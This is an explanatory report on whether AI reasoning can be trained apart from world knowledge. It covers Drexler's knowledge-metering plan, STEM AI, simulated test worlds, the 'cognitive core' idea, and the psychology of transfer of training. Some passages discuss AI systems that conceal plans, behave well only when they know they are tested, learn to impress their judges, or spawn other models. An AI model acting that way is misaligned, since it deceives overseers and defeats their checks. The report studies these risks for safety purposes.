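# Can General Reasoning Be Trained Apart from World Knowledge and Then Safely Transferred?

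## What do knowledge, reasoning and transfer mean here?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Such models can recite facts and work through problems, and they acquire both abilities largely from the same text. Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safer, including one by the technologist Eric Drexler, would separate these abilities. Developers would build a system that reasons well but knows little about the world, and people would supply only the knowledge a task needs. Whether this could work depends partly on whether reasoning skills learned on one kind of material carry over to another. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share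 components.

### Recall and inference

World knowledge is information about how things happen to be, such as names, dates, properties, procedures and events. Reasoning is deriving a conclusion or solution in several steps from information given or recalled. Most interesting tasks need both. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reprints an examination question about a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's ploughing tractor. He has no history of asthma and does not smoke. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are small, he wheezes throughout both lungs, and his pulse is 65. What is the best treatment? A doctor might work out the answer as follows.

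1. Small pupils, sweating and wheezing together suggest an excess of acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use to signal to muscles and glands. (Recalled)
2. This man has all three signs, and 65 is a slow pulse for someone struggling to breathe, so he probably has such an excess and not a first attack of asthma. (Inferred)
3. Organophosphate pesticides, which farmers use, stop the body from breaking acetylcholine down. (Recalled)
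4. He was handling farm machinery when he fell ill, so a pesticide has probably poisoned him. (Inferred)
5. Atropine blocks much of what acetylcholine does, and pralidoxime restores the enzyme that breaks it down. (Recalled)
6. He should have atropine and pralidoxime. (Inferred)

However carefully the doctor reasons, he can't work out the treatment without the facts in steps 1, 3 and 5, and he needs the other steps to apply those facts to the patient. Another question that Thapa and colleagues reprint asks which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock. Answering that one, by contrast, only requires knowing that the element is selenium.

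The line between knowledge and reasoning is not sharp. Thapa and colleagues trained a program to sort the questions in 11 medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and it classed only 32.8% of them as mainly reasoning. But when they asked a medical expert to sort 100 questions that already had labels, the expert agreed with the labels 79% of the time, and a rule based only on question length reached 72%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore treat the two as ends of a continuum and place each task by how much the solver must transform information to reach the answer, by calculating, comparing, combining or keeping track of changes.

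*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applies the distinction to single steps of an answer. Its Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose factual content agrees with medical textbooks. Its measure of reasoning, information gain, uses a second language model to estimate how probable the correct answer is after each step. For an answer with t steps, information gain is the average of PPL(i−1) − PPL(i) over all t steps, where PPL(i) is the second model's perplexity after step i. Perplexity falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The two measures can disagree, because a step may rest on a false fact and still lead towards the right answer, or may be true but of no use. Information gain also includes some recall as well as inference, because a step that merely states the decisive fact makes the correct answer more probable.

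In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models to label each step of their answers as memory or reasoning. On questions that each require several facts, another model acting as judge accepted 94% of the memory labels and 71% of the reasoning labels, so recall seems easier to identify than reasoning. However, these labels describe written text, and a model that labels its steps correctly need not have separate internal processes for memory and reasoning.

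One objection is that knowledge and reasoning are too entangled to sort this way. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), who favour separating them, illustrate the objection in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* with someone pouring unbearably hot coffee into a cup. Most people would guess that the cup is porcelain and not metal, but it is hard to say whether they infer this from how metal conducts heat or remember what people do. Han and colleagues add that an agent which often faces the same problem will do better to store the answer than to derive it every time. That seems right, and it means that whether a question takes recall or reasoning depends on who is answering. A doctor who has treated forty poisoned farm workers sees a patient's pupils and remembers to give atropine, while a student has to reason through all six steps.

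### What a reasoner can work out for itself

Any plan to limit what a system knows depends on the difference between derivable and contingent knowledge. Derivable knowledge is knowledge that a strong enough reasoner can work out from what it already has, as a mathematician works out a theorem. Contingent knowledge has to come from observation or from being told. Vocabulary is a clear example, since no principle implies that the French for "dog" is "chien". The philosopher David Hume made a similar division in his *Enquiry* of 1748. He separated "relations of ideas", such as the truth that three times five is half of thirty, from "matters of fact", which we have to learn from experience.

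Philosophers use "contingent" a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* defines a contingent proposition as one that could have been false, however anyone comes to know it. The reference article *a priori and a posteriori* warns against confusing whether a proposition is contingent with how it is known. Neptune's existence is contingent in the philosophers' sense, because the planet might never have existed. But in 1846, before any astronomer had identified Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier calculated roughly where it had to be from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Neptune was therefore derivable for someone with those observations and Newton's laws. Which facts are derivable depends on what else the reasoner knows, and a better reasoner can derive more of them.

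### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying what was learned in one setting to another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near when the two fields are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. They also give a laboratory example, the "n-back" task, in which a person watches a series of items and reports whether the current one matches the item n places earlier. Practice with n = 2 produces near transfer if it improves performance with n = 3, and far transfer if it raises a score on an intelligence test.

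The distance between the setting where something is learned and the setting where it is used has several dimensions. *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), a survey of cognitive psychology in education, describes a scheme by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci that compares the two settings by field of knowledge, place, time, purpose, social situation and modality (speech or writing, for instance). If a student meets the same kind of algebra problem a year later in a shop, the time and place have changed but the field of knowledge has not. The survey also distinguishes the ability to see how examples relate from a sense of when to look for the relation. A learner needs both, and someone who has the first can still fail to transfer what they learned because they lack the second.

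Learning Chinese is an imperfect test of whether reasoning transfers from algebra, because much of it consists of contingent knowledge, such as thousands of words and characters that skill in algebra can't supply. If algebra students do no better at Chinese than other students, their reasoning may not have transferred, or learning Chinese may just require little reasoning. A fair test of far transfer in reasoning has to supply the facts of the new field, or at least use a field that requires few.

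### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed a similar divide in adult mental capacity, between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations, whether the material is new or old. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that a person first formed by using fluid ability but that no longer require fresh insight. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) shows from the two men's letters that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb, who had been testing people after brain surgery. One of Hebb's patients, a man of 30 who had lost his right temporal lobe eight years earlier, scored well above average on language tests but below average on puzzles with blocks and mazes, a gap that a single intelligence score would have hidden.

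"Fluid" and "crystallized" abilities correspond only loosely to reasoning and world knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) counts speed and memory among the fluid abilities, and numeracy and specialised skills among the crystallized ones, along with vocabulary and history. A mathematician's practised methods of proof are therefore crystallized, even though they are ways of working things out rather than facts about the world. A reasoner designed to know little would presumably still need a good deal of crystallized skill.

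Cattell also thought that people use fluid ability to gain crystallized ability, and that influence runs only in that direction. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of completing visual patterns, and 566 of them returned about a year and a half later. Those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, as Cattell would expect, but those who began with a larger vocabulary also gained more in reasoning. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the data far better than the one-way model. Nobody in the study received any training, so something else, such as reading, might have caused both gains. Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues studied later life in *A strong dependency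 between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities* (2022), and found that people who lose more fluid ability tend to gain less crystallized ability, or even to lose some. Fluid and crystallized ability can therefore be distinguished in people, but they are far from independent.

### How a language model comes to know things

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Each stage adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes.

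Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In the notation of Han and colleagues, training maximises the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ) over every position t in every text, where x_t is the token at that position and θ stands for the weights. This formula does not distinguish facts from inferences, though predicting the word after "the capital of France is" takes a fact and predicting what follows "5 + 3 =" takes addition or a memory of that sum. Han and colleagues point out that a model can also lower its error by learning surface regularities, such as that an equals sign tends to follow a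 plus sign and a number. They add that most text on the internet records the results of people's thinking without the steps.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or program scores its attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. RL needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but no worked examples to imitate. This is one reason developers rely on it for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

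All of this ends up in the same weights, with no separate entry for each fact. Researchers call what the weights hold parametric knowledge, and they have had some success in tracing it. Most current models are a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at each position. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier work that links factual associations to feed-forward networks in the lower and middle layers, and some arithmetic and multi-step computation to the upper layers. They add that the separation is not strict.

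Information can also reach a model through its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the user can inspect the information, correct it or leave it out next time. Parametric knowledge, by contrast, is present in every task, and nobody can list it in full. For a system meant to hold little knowledge, the prompt is the obvious way to supply the information a task needs.

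Putting all the necessary information in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Wang and colleagues note evidence that models sometimes fall back on parametric memory, meaning what they learned in training, even then. Han and colleagues give an example from Python, a programming language that numbers the items of a list from 0. When asked to write Python code that numbered them from 1, many models of the time still counted from 0. A model may also have a full set of rules and lack the skill to apply them. Han and colleagues gave six models the complete rules of an obscure programming language called Befunge, with explained examples. Several could write programs that printed two-letter words, but none wrote a working program for factorials. Those models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about present ones, but the gap between having rules and being able to use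 them is general.

### Three meanings of "apart"

People who speak of reasoning "apart" from knowledge may have any of three things in mind.

People who say reasoning can be trained apart from knowledge may mean that it can develop from training data without facts about the world. Han and colleagues propose that models first learn to reason on synthetic tasks, such as logic games with a small set of symbols and randomly generated rules, and train on natural language only afterwards. The designers supply any knowledge these tasks contain.

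Or they may mean that reasoning and facts occupy different parts of a system. Researchers might find this division in an ordinary model. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reports that knowledge resides mainly in the lower layers and that reasoning operates in the higher ones. Engineers might also build the division in. Han and colleagues suggest a reasoning network that works on a small amount of text at a time and fetches what it needs from an external memory. Only a boundary that engineers design, rather than a tendency that researchers measure, lets anyone swap the memory for another.

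The remaining possibility is removal, in which developers try to make a trained model lose the facts it has learned but keep its ability to reason. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) starts from the premise that facts and reasoning share the same weights. It proposes reaching what its title calls a "pure neural logic core" through unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had.

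Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. If a model learns to reason from symbol games alone, later training on ordinary text may still store facts in the same weights that do the reasoning. Even if facts sit mostly in the lower layers, deleting them may damage the reasoning too, because the upper layers work on the lower layers' output. Only an experiment that intervenes on the layers can test this. Wang and colleagues did not intervene, and they present their internal measurements as associations. Finally, a model that still reasons after successful unlearning had facts available when it learned to reason, and it may have needed them to do so. Hebb described a similar gap in people, though in his case knowledge survives the loss of ability. He held that a person may need intellectual power to acquire a superior way of responding but not to keep it. For example, an adult whose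 vocabulary survives a brain injury that ruins other abilities has not shown that a child could have learned the words without those abilities.

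## Why build a system that reasons well but knows little?

People want such a system for two main reasons. Some safety researchers hope that a system that lacks certain facts can't carry out harmful plans that depend on them. Some engineers hope that a model that stores few facts will be small, cheap and perhaps better at thinking. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives a detailed plan for building such a system for safety reasons.

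### Compressing a system until the facts drop out

Drexler's plan is for an emergency in which AI systems can build better AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, economic pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and nobody has found a way to make a superintelligent agent safe. In that situation, he wants to gain time and let people use very capable problem-solvers, perhaps even on the safety problem itself, without creating a system that pursues its own goals in the world.

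He starts from an "improvement operator", which turns one AI system into another:

Improve(designer, original, metric) → new system

The designer is an AI system that rewrites the original, and the metric defines what counts as an improvement. Using performance on a broad range of tasks as the metric will produce a smarter system, while using size will produce a smaller one that must still perform adequately. Drexler would use one capable system as both designer and original, with minimum description length (MDL) as the metric. The description length of a system S, written L(S), is the number of bits needed to specify it completely. The operator therefore looks for the S with the smallest L(S) that still passes a set of tests.

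These tests measure what a system can do after it has studied a curriculum, so it doesn't need to know the material beforehand. The spellings of 50,000 English words, for example, take up roughly half a megabyte. A system that can learn them from the curriculum passes the same tests without storing them in advance, so compression should remove them. The system can't recover such contingent knowledge by reasoning. Drexler asks how it would guess whether it needed a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). He applies the same argument to history, most of biology, and even the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. He expects the remaining knowledge to be in mathematics, logic, statistics and similar subjects.

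Plans for acting on the world should be discarded too. A plan to disable a particular power grid has to include details of that grid, and a system doesn't need those details to learn. Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside parts it needs for the tests. He answers that the designer could rebuild those parts from scratch in a compact form, discarding a convoluted structure without anyone having to understand it.

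That answer requires a cooperative designer. Drexler assumes that AI systems will become able to improve AI before they become dangerous agents, or that developers can return to a harmless early version and start again. Language models fit this plan poorly because they absorb broad world knowledge in pretraining, before they are of any use in AI research. Developers therefore have no early version that is both skilled and ignorant, and compression would have to start from a system that already knows a great deal about people and computers.

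How much knowledge compression removes also depends on details that Drexler leaves open. If the tests allow little time for study, a fact that speeds up learning in many curricula may be worth keeping despite the bits it adds. He also suggests that a description could use almost no bits to refer to ready-made algorithms in a library. Any facts inside the library would then not count toward the description's length.

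Drexler argues that a general learner can start with little knowledge, and points to infants, who begin without any vocabulary and sometimes become professors. But infants can't reason well yet, and those who become professors spend decades acquiring knowledge first. Drexler also cites deep learning as a precedent for separating learning from knowledge, since the code that defines and trains a language model is short and contains almost no facts about the world. This is a good precedent for learning but a weaker one for reasoning, because a language model can't reason until it has trained on a great deal of data.

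### From empty learner to aircraft designer

A minimal learner is useless until someone teaches it. Drexler would use "knowledge metering" to control what it learns, by limiting and auditing the information it receives. One of his examples is a system that designs hypersonic aircraft. Developers might build it like this.

1. They train the minimal learner on generic material that improves its ability to learn.
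2. They copy the result and teach each copy a speciality. The aircraft designer studies structures, mechanics, heat and aerodynamics, but not language, politics or geophysics.
3. They may compress each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its own task requires and perhaps loses the ability to learn anything else.
4. They start every job from the same saved state, a practice Drexler calls "checkpoint/restart". If one customer's specification happens to reveal something about the outside world, the system that works on the next job won't have it.
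5. They connect specialists so that together they can do work that none could do alone.

Drexler outlines an engineering service as an example of the final step. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the requirements in the customer's language and draws diagrams. Another program turns these into a formal description in physical terms. Some specialist systems then generate designs, others test them in simulation, and a "curator" stores the best in a catalogue for later use. A translating program explains the results to the customer. The specialists that solve the engineering problem never take part in the conversation, so they can be built with knowledge of physics but none of people. The service improves with experience only by adding designs to the catalogue.

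Drexler acknowledges that when a system receives samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Even his aircraft designer would be difficult to keep ignorant of geophysics, because it needs to know how air pressure and density change with height. Dividing the rate at which pressure falls with height by the density gives the strength of the planet's gravity. That inference is harmless, but it shows how a system can learn a fact from material that developers had good reason to supply.

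Specialists that are each safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Drexler notes that designing a circuit and planning a strategy both involve finding means to an end, and that there is no sharp line between them. He concludes that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, though they could widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

### What changed in 2019

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave restricted knowledge a smaller role. He now described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with its own task, and listed knowledge metering, compression and checkpoints among the controls developers could apply if needed. He also argued that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge.

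Drexler's main example is translation. A system needs to know about human motives, sport, cultural references and technical subjects to translate well, even though it only turns one piece of text into another. Drexler adds that the parts of such a system would do better if their knowledge overlapped. A part that handles chemistry textbooks benefits from knowledge of mathematics, and one that handles the history of chemistry benefits from knowledge of chemistry and general history. Engineers who want good performance would therefore blur the boundaries that knowledge metering needs.

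Translation was a convenient example in 2019 because translation systems did little else. Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, which can also write software or plan a trip. A system with broad knowledge may still be limited to a narrow task, but developers have to enforce that limit.

Drexler was firmer about inference than before, arguing that its limits are real, though they may be fuzzy. He said that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language, and that one part of a system can't pass on information it doesn't have. This seems right for arbitrary facts such as names and dates. It helps less with facts that can be partly derived, like the strength of gravity in the aircraft case, and many dangerous facts in chemistry or biology may be like that.

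### Systems that know nothing about people

A developer could also withhold only knowledge about human beings. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Such a model would be worse at tricking people because it would never have learned how they think, but it might still help cure diseases or invent new materials.

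Hubinger saw several problems with a model that considers only scientific questions. It might create a second model that considers other things. It would also help little in making other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. So its inventions might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the general case for this kind of ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models*. By "human models" they mean models of what people value, approve of or do. They imagine an AI system that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers first try it on several invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the system more with the real city if it had no human model, because it would then have had no way to aim for designs that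 merely look good.

Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, that every good design looks good, and that so does one bad design in ten. By Bayes' theorem, a design that looks good is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system learns what impresses its judges, so that nine bad designs in ten look good, the probability drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. The judges are as careful as before, but their approval is now weak evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

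They also argue that a faulty system can do more harm if it knows what people care about. In 2019, OpenAI researchers had a small accident of this kind while training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward overnight. Their instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose. A system that knew nothing about the raters' preferences could not have learned which output they liked least.

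However, it is hard to keep information about people out of a system. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a transport network is for people to use, so even describing the task reveals something about them. Abstract puzzles reveal a little about their designers. If people supervise a system closely and correct its reasoning, it will learn about them from the corrections. A system without a human model is also hard to instruct, because it can't infer what its users left unsaid.

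Drexler drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He proposed training systems on news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve of, then using these predictions to check other systems' plans. The two sides disagree about whether knowledge of people does more to help a system deceive them or avoid doing what they would hate. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers should decide early whether to model people, and should either do it very well or not at all. By training on human writing, developers of language models have in practice chosen to model people. They can still withhold knowledge of narrower subjects by filtering those subjects out of the training data.

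### A simulated world that conceals ours

A developer might instead let a system learn about minds while hiding the rest of our world from it. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes raising AI agents among other agents, so that they come to understand others and, if the design is right, care about them. They would live in a "simbox", a simulated world with little technology, perhaps with magic in its place. They would have no concept of computation or simulation, so they could not easily suspect that their world was simulated. For the riskier agents, little or nothing would leave the simulation except a score.

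The concealment is partly meant to make the test reliable, because an agent that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its real aims. Cannell has the same concern about religion. If the agents came to believe that a god would judge them after death, they might act kindly for the reward, and the developers would learn little about their motives. He would therefore design worlds where such beliefs don't arise, or where the imagined god rewards something unrelated to kindness.

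Ignorance is also meant to keep the agents weak. Cannell argues that training data limits what any real agent can do, however good its design. If John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, and more probably a farmer. This is a good reason to expect the simulation to contain the agents. But it also implies that much of a genius's ability comes from what the genius has learned, which is a problem for anyone who wants a system that knows little and is still powerful.

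Cannell avoids that difficulty by making the ignorance temporary. Developers would test designs in the simulation and then use the successful ones in the real world, with real knowledge. The scheme therefore depends on the test predicting how an agent will behave after it learns about computers, money and modern weapons, none of which it could have misused in the simulation.

### The engineers' "cognitive core"

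Engineers have reached a similar idea, mainly for reasons other than safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, calls it the "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are too good at memorising. A model can recite a whole string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. Karpathy thinks people benefit from their poor memory because it forces them to look for general patterns. He would like to remove most of a model's memory but keep what he calls "the algorithms for thought", along with skills such as knowing what an experiment is.

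Karpathy guessed that in 20 years a core with about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation. He estimated that the best models of the day had around a trillion. The core would recognise when it didn't know a fact and look it up. Patel was surprised that it would need even a billion, because small models were improving so quickly. He said a recent model with 20 billion parameters was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he believed had more than a trillion. Karpathy replied that the internet is terrible training material, so better data could bring large gains.

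*Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, by Goedecke, makes the practical case for such a system. When someone asks a model which email in their inbox is most important, the computer has to use every weight, including those that store the order of the kings of England. A short summary from a search would supply any background the model needed with a tiny fraction of the computation. A small enough model could also run all day on a phone. Goedecke points out that GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored roughly 44% on MMLU, a benchmark of language, mathematics and general knowledge, while a more recent model 58 times smaller scored about 65%.

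These gains are weaker evidence for a cognitive core than they look. MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so the small model has not given up facts in exchange for skill. Many small models also learn by distillation, in a different sense from Drexler's. The small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model assigns to each possible next token, which gives it much more information than the text alone. But the large model learned from text full of facts, so the small model's success doesn't show whether anyone could have produced the same reasoning without them.

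Goedecke doubts that a small model that knows little could reason well. People learn a technique from particular examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. If a model's reasoning depends on its memory of such examples, removing them may also remove the technique. He also cites work at Anthropic, which found that larger models form more abstract concepts. A small model may have a pattern of activity for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such broad concepts, and broad concepts need many parameters, a tiny core won't reason well even if it is very good at looking things up. Han and colleagues propose training models on synthetic tasks first, which is one attempt to provide the practice without the facts.

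Even a successful core might do little for safety. Karpathy wants it to look up whatever it needs, and a model with free access to the internet can gain world knowledge as soon as it searches. For Drexler's purposes, people would have to control the lookups as strictly as the training data.

### Four premises

Each of these plans relies on at least one of the following premises.

1. A system can learn to reason without world knowledge. Drexler could manage with something weaker, since he starts from a knowledgeable system and needs its abilities to survive compression. If neither is possible, nobody can build the system in the first place.

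2. Its reasoning still works when people supply new knowledge. A system that learned to reason on abstract puzzles has to reason just as well about hot metal and thin air, or it will be safe but useless.

3. It can't work out or fetch the knowledge that people withhold. A search tool can defeat this premise immediately, and so can a good enough chain of inference. The better a system is at using a few supplied facts, the more it can derive from them, so the skill that makes it useful also makes it harder to keep ignorant.

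4. Its good conduct persists once it has more knowledge. Cannell's agents have to leave the simulation, and Drexler's specialists have to work together. If conduct changes with knowledge, developers will have tested one system and released another.

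## Does exercising the mind on one subject strengthen it for others?

For centuries, many European and American educators believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that studying certain subjects strengthens general mental powers that can then be used in any subject. Bennett (1907), in *Formal Discipline*, described it as the notion that mental power is a sort of entity that a person can turn in any direction. If the doctrine is right, a pupil who learns to reason in geometry needs only the facts of law or medicine to reason well in those fields too, and Drexler's plan has a human precedent.

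### The case for Latin and geometry

Believers usually pictured the mind as a set of faculties, such as memory, attention, observation and reason. They thought exercise strengthened a faculty much as it strengthens a muscle, whatever the material. Latin exercised the memory because pupils had to learn its many word endings by heart, and mathematics exercised reason. Geometry seemed especially suitable because a pupil has to prove each theorem from a few stated assumptions and can't rely on opinion. The English educator Joseph Payne thought that arithmetic gave young children habits of attention, orderly argument and accuracy better than any other subject at that stage.

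*Mental Discipline and Educational Values* (Heck, 1912) traces the first clear statement of the doctrine to the seventeenth century, especially to John Locke. By then modern languages were replacing Latin in literature and government, so Latin teachers needed a new reason to teach it. They argued that the process of learning matters more than what is learned. Dullness even came to be seen as a merit, because memory supposedly grew best on material that did not interest the child.

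The argument could be right even though it was convenient for Latin teachers. Heck quotes a defender named Hugh, who in 1898 compared such studies to gymnastics, whose only use is their effect on the body. Edward Youmans had already called this kind of exercise wasteful in 1867. He complained that pupils learned a useless fact to prepare them for a useful one, when learning the useful fact took no more effort and exercised the mind as well. John Adams, a follower of the German philosopher Johann Herbart, denied that the mind is a knife that any whetstone can sharpen for any purpose. William James had tested the effect of memorising poetry by 1890, but most of the dispute went on without measurements.

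### Estimating areas and marking words

In 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth published *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, the first of three papers that supplied some evidence on this question. They tested people on one task, trained them on another until they improved, and then repeated the first test.

In the experiment described most fully, six people estimated the areas of pieces of paper, using drawings of three squares of known size as a guide. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they took the original test again without checking their answers.

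By the end of practice, their average error on rectangles was only about 2 square centimetres. In the test, the average error fell by half on rectangles of the same shape, from 14 to 7. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, it fell by only a fifth, from nearly 18 to 14. The six people also differed greatly. W.'s error fell from 11.6 to 3.3 on rectangles but rose from 17 to 20 on the other shapes. Be. improved more on the other shapes than on rectangles, apparently by noticing a constant error and making a habit of correcting it. Skill could differ even between neighbouring sizes, and one person's typical error was twice as large at 41 square centimetres as at 42.

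Thorndike and Woodworth found that the benefit also tended to shrink as sizes got further from those used in training. One woman, N., practised on rectangles of 20 to 60 square centimetres until her error was a quarter of what it had been on her first round with answers. Her error fell to 30% of its earlier level on irregular shapes of roughly the same size, but only to 61% on larger shapes. W. practised on lines of up to an inch and a half and ended with less than a quarter of the original error, but W.'s total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11.

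N.'s results also show how easily people can mistake a new piece of information for better judgement. At first she knew little about a centimetre except how many make an inch. She then spent two minutes looking at areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 square centimetres. This reduced her average error on four small test shapes from 22.7 to 8.8, and 28 rounds of practice reduced it only to 6.0. In this report's terms, most of her improvement on those shapes came from a bit of world knowledge.

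The third paper concerns attention to detail, which teachers hoped to train through spelling and grammar. Thorndike and Woodworth had people mark certain kinds of word on printed pages. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one participant, W., was 30% faster and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, W. was only 4% faster and made 50 errors instead of 15.

The experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. Two of the subjects in many of them, T. and W., may well have been the experimenters. Eight other people took three of the word-marking tests twice without training in between, and were 5% to 14% faster the second time. Some of the trained group's apparent transfer was therefore probably familiarity with the test, which further weakens the case for formal discipline.

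But these experiments tested perceptual skills, such as judging areas and spotting verbs, rather than reasoning, which might carry over better. Thorndike and Woodworth also accepted that training might help people learn a new task faster even if it didn't help them perform it at first. Their tests could not detect this benefit, which is the one that matters most for Drexler's minimal learner.

### Identical elements

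Thorndike and Woodworth drew the theory of identical elements from these results. They wrote that practice probably spreads "only where identical elements are concerned in the influencing and influenced function". In 1903 Thorndike added that the change in the second ability is exactly the change that results from improving the elements it shares with the first.

Thorndike's own example was addition and multiplication. Suppose a child multiplies 47 by 6 on paper.

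1. She recalls that 7 × 6 is 42, writes down 2 and carries 4. (3 seconds)
2. She recalls that 4 × 6 is 24. (3 seconds)
3. She adds the carried 4 to get 28. (4 seconds)
4. She writes 28 in front of the 2 and gets 282. (2 seconds)

If a month of practice at addition halves the time she needs for step 3, the whole problem will take 10 seconds instead of 12, or 17% less time. If she multiplies 21 by 4, which involves no carrying, the theory predicts almost no improvement. The small gain would come from eye movements and the habit of ignoring everything except the numbers, which Thorndike thought addition and multiplication also share. Formal discipline would predict a benefit for both problems, because they exercise the same faculty.

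Thorndike and Woodworth counted thoughts among the elements that two tasks can share. Someone judging the size of a triangle may think that it is about as big as a certain rectangle, and remember that the rectangle was 49 square centimetres. That idea is then used in both tasks. They also thought that a person's frame of mind mattered, and that guessing with the answers at hand was largely a different ability from guessing without them. In 1903 Thorndike named ideas of method and general principles among the most important elements that two school subjects can share. People often read him as a crude behaviourist who thought that learning only attaches fixed responses to fixed stimuli. One phrase in the 1901 papers can encourage this reading, because it describes the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". But Thorndike and Woodworth were attacking a theory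 of schooling, twelve years before John Watson launched behaviourism as a movement.

### School subjects and reasoning scores

In 1924 Thorndike published a much larger study, this time of the subjects taught in schools. He gave more than 8,000 secondary-school pupils tests of general intelligence, which included reasoning, and tested them again a year later. He then compared pupils who took the same subjects except for one, such as mathematics in place of cooking. In 1927 he and two colleagues published a second study, which added about 5,000 pupils. The table gives the estimated effect of each group of subjects in points on the tests.

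| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | +2.33 | +3.64 | +2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | +0.27 | +5.50 | +2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | +2.64 | +2.77 | +2.71 |
| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | +2.92 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Physical training | +0.66 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Latin, French | +1.64 | −0.07 | +0.79 |
| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
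| Biology, agriculture and related subjects | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

Latin did no better than physical training. Mathematics came first, with bookkeeping close behind. The estimates were also unstable, with the one for civics and related subjects jumping from 0.27 to 5.50. Thorndike concluded that the choice of subject made very little difference compared with a pupil's initial ability.

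Thorndike also explained why some subjects had seemed to train the mind. Able pupils gain more in a year than weaker ones, whatever they study, and for generations schools had sent able pupils to Latin and Greek. Teachers saw Latin pupils become good thinkers and credited Latin. Thorndike thought that if the ablest pupils all took physical education and dramatic art instead, those subjects would seem to make good thinkers too.

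This is strong evidence against any special benefit from studying Latin, though Thorndike didn't assign pupils to subjects at random, so the groups may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The study is much weaker evidence about schooling as a whole, because all the pupils were studying something, and if every subject improved reasoning equally, a comparison between subjects would show no effect.

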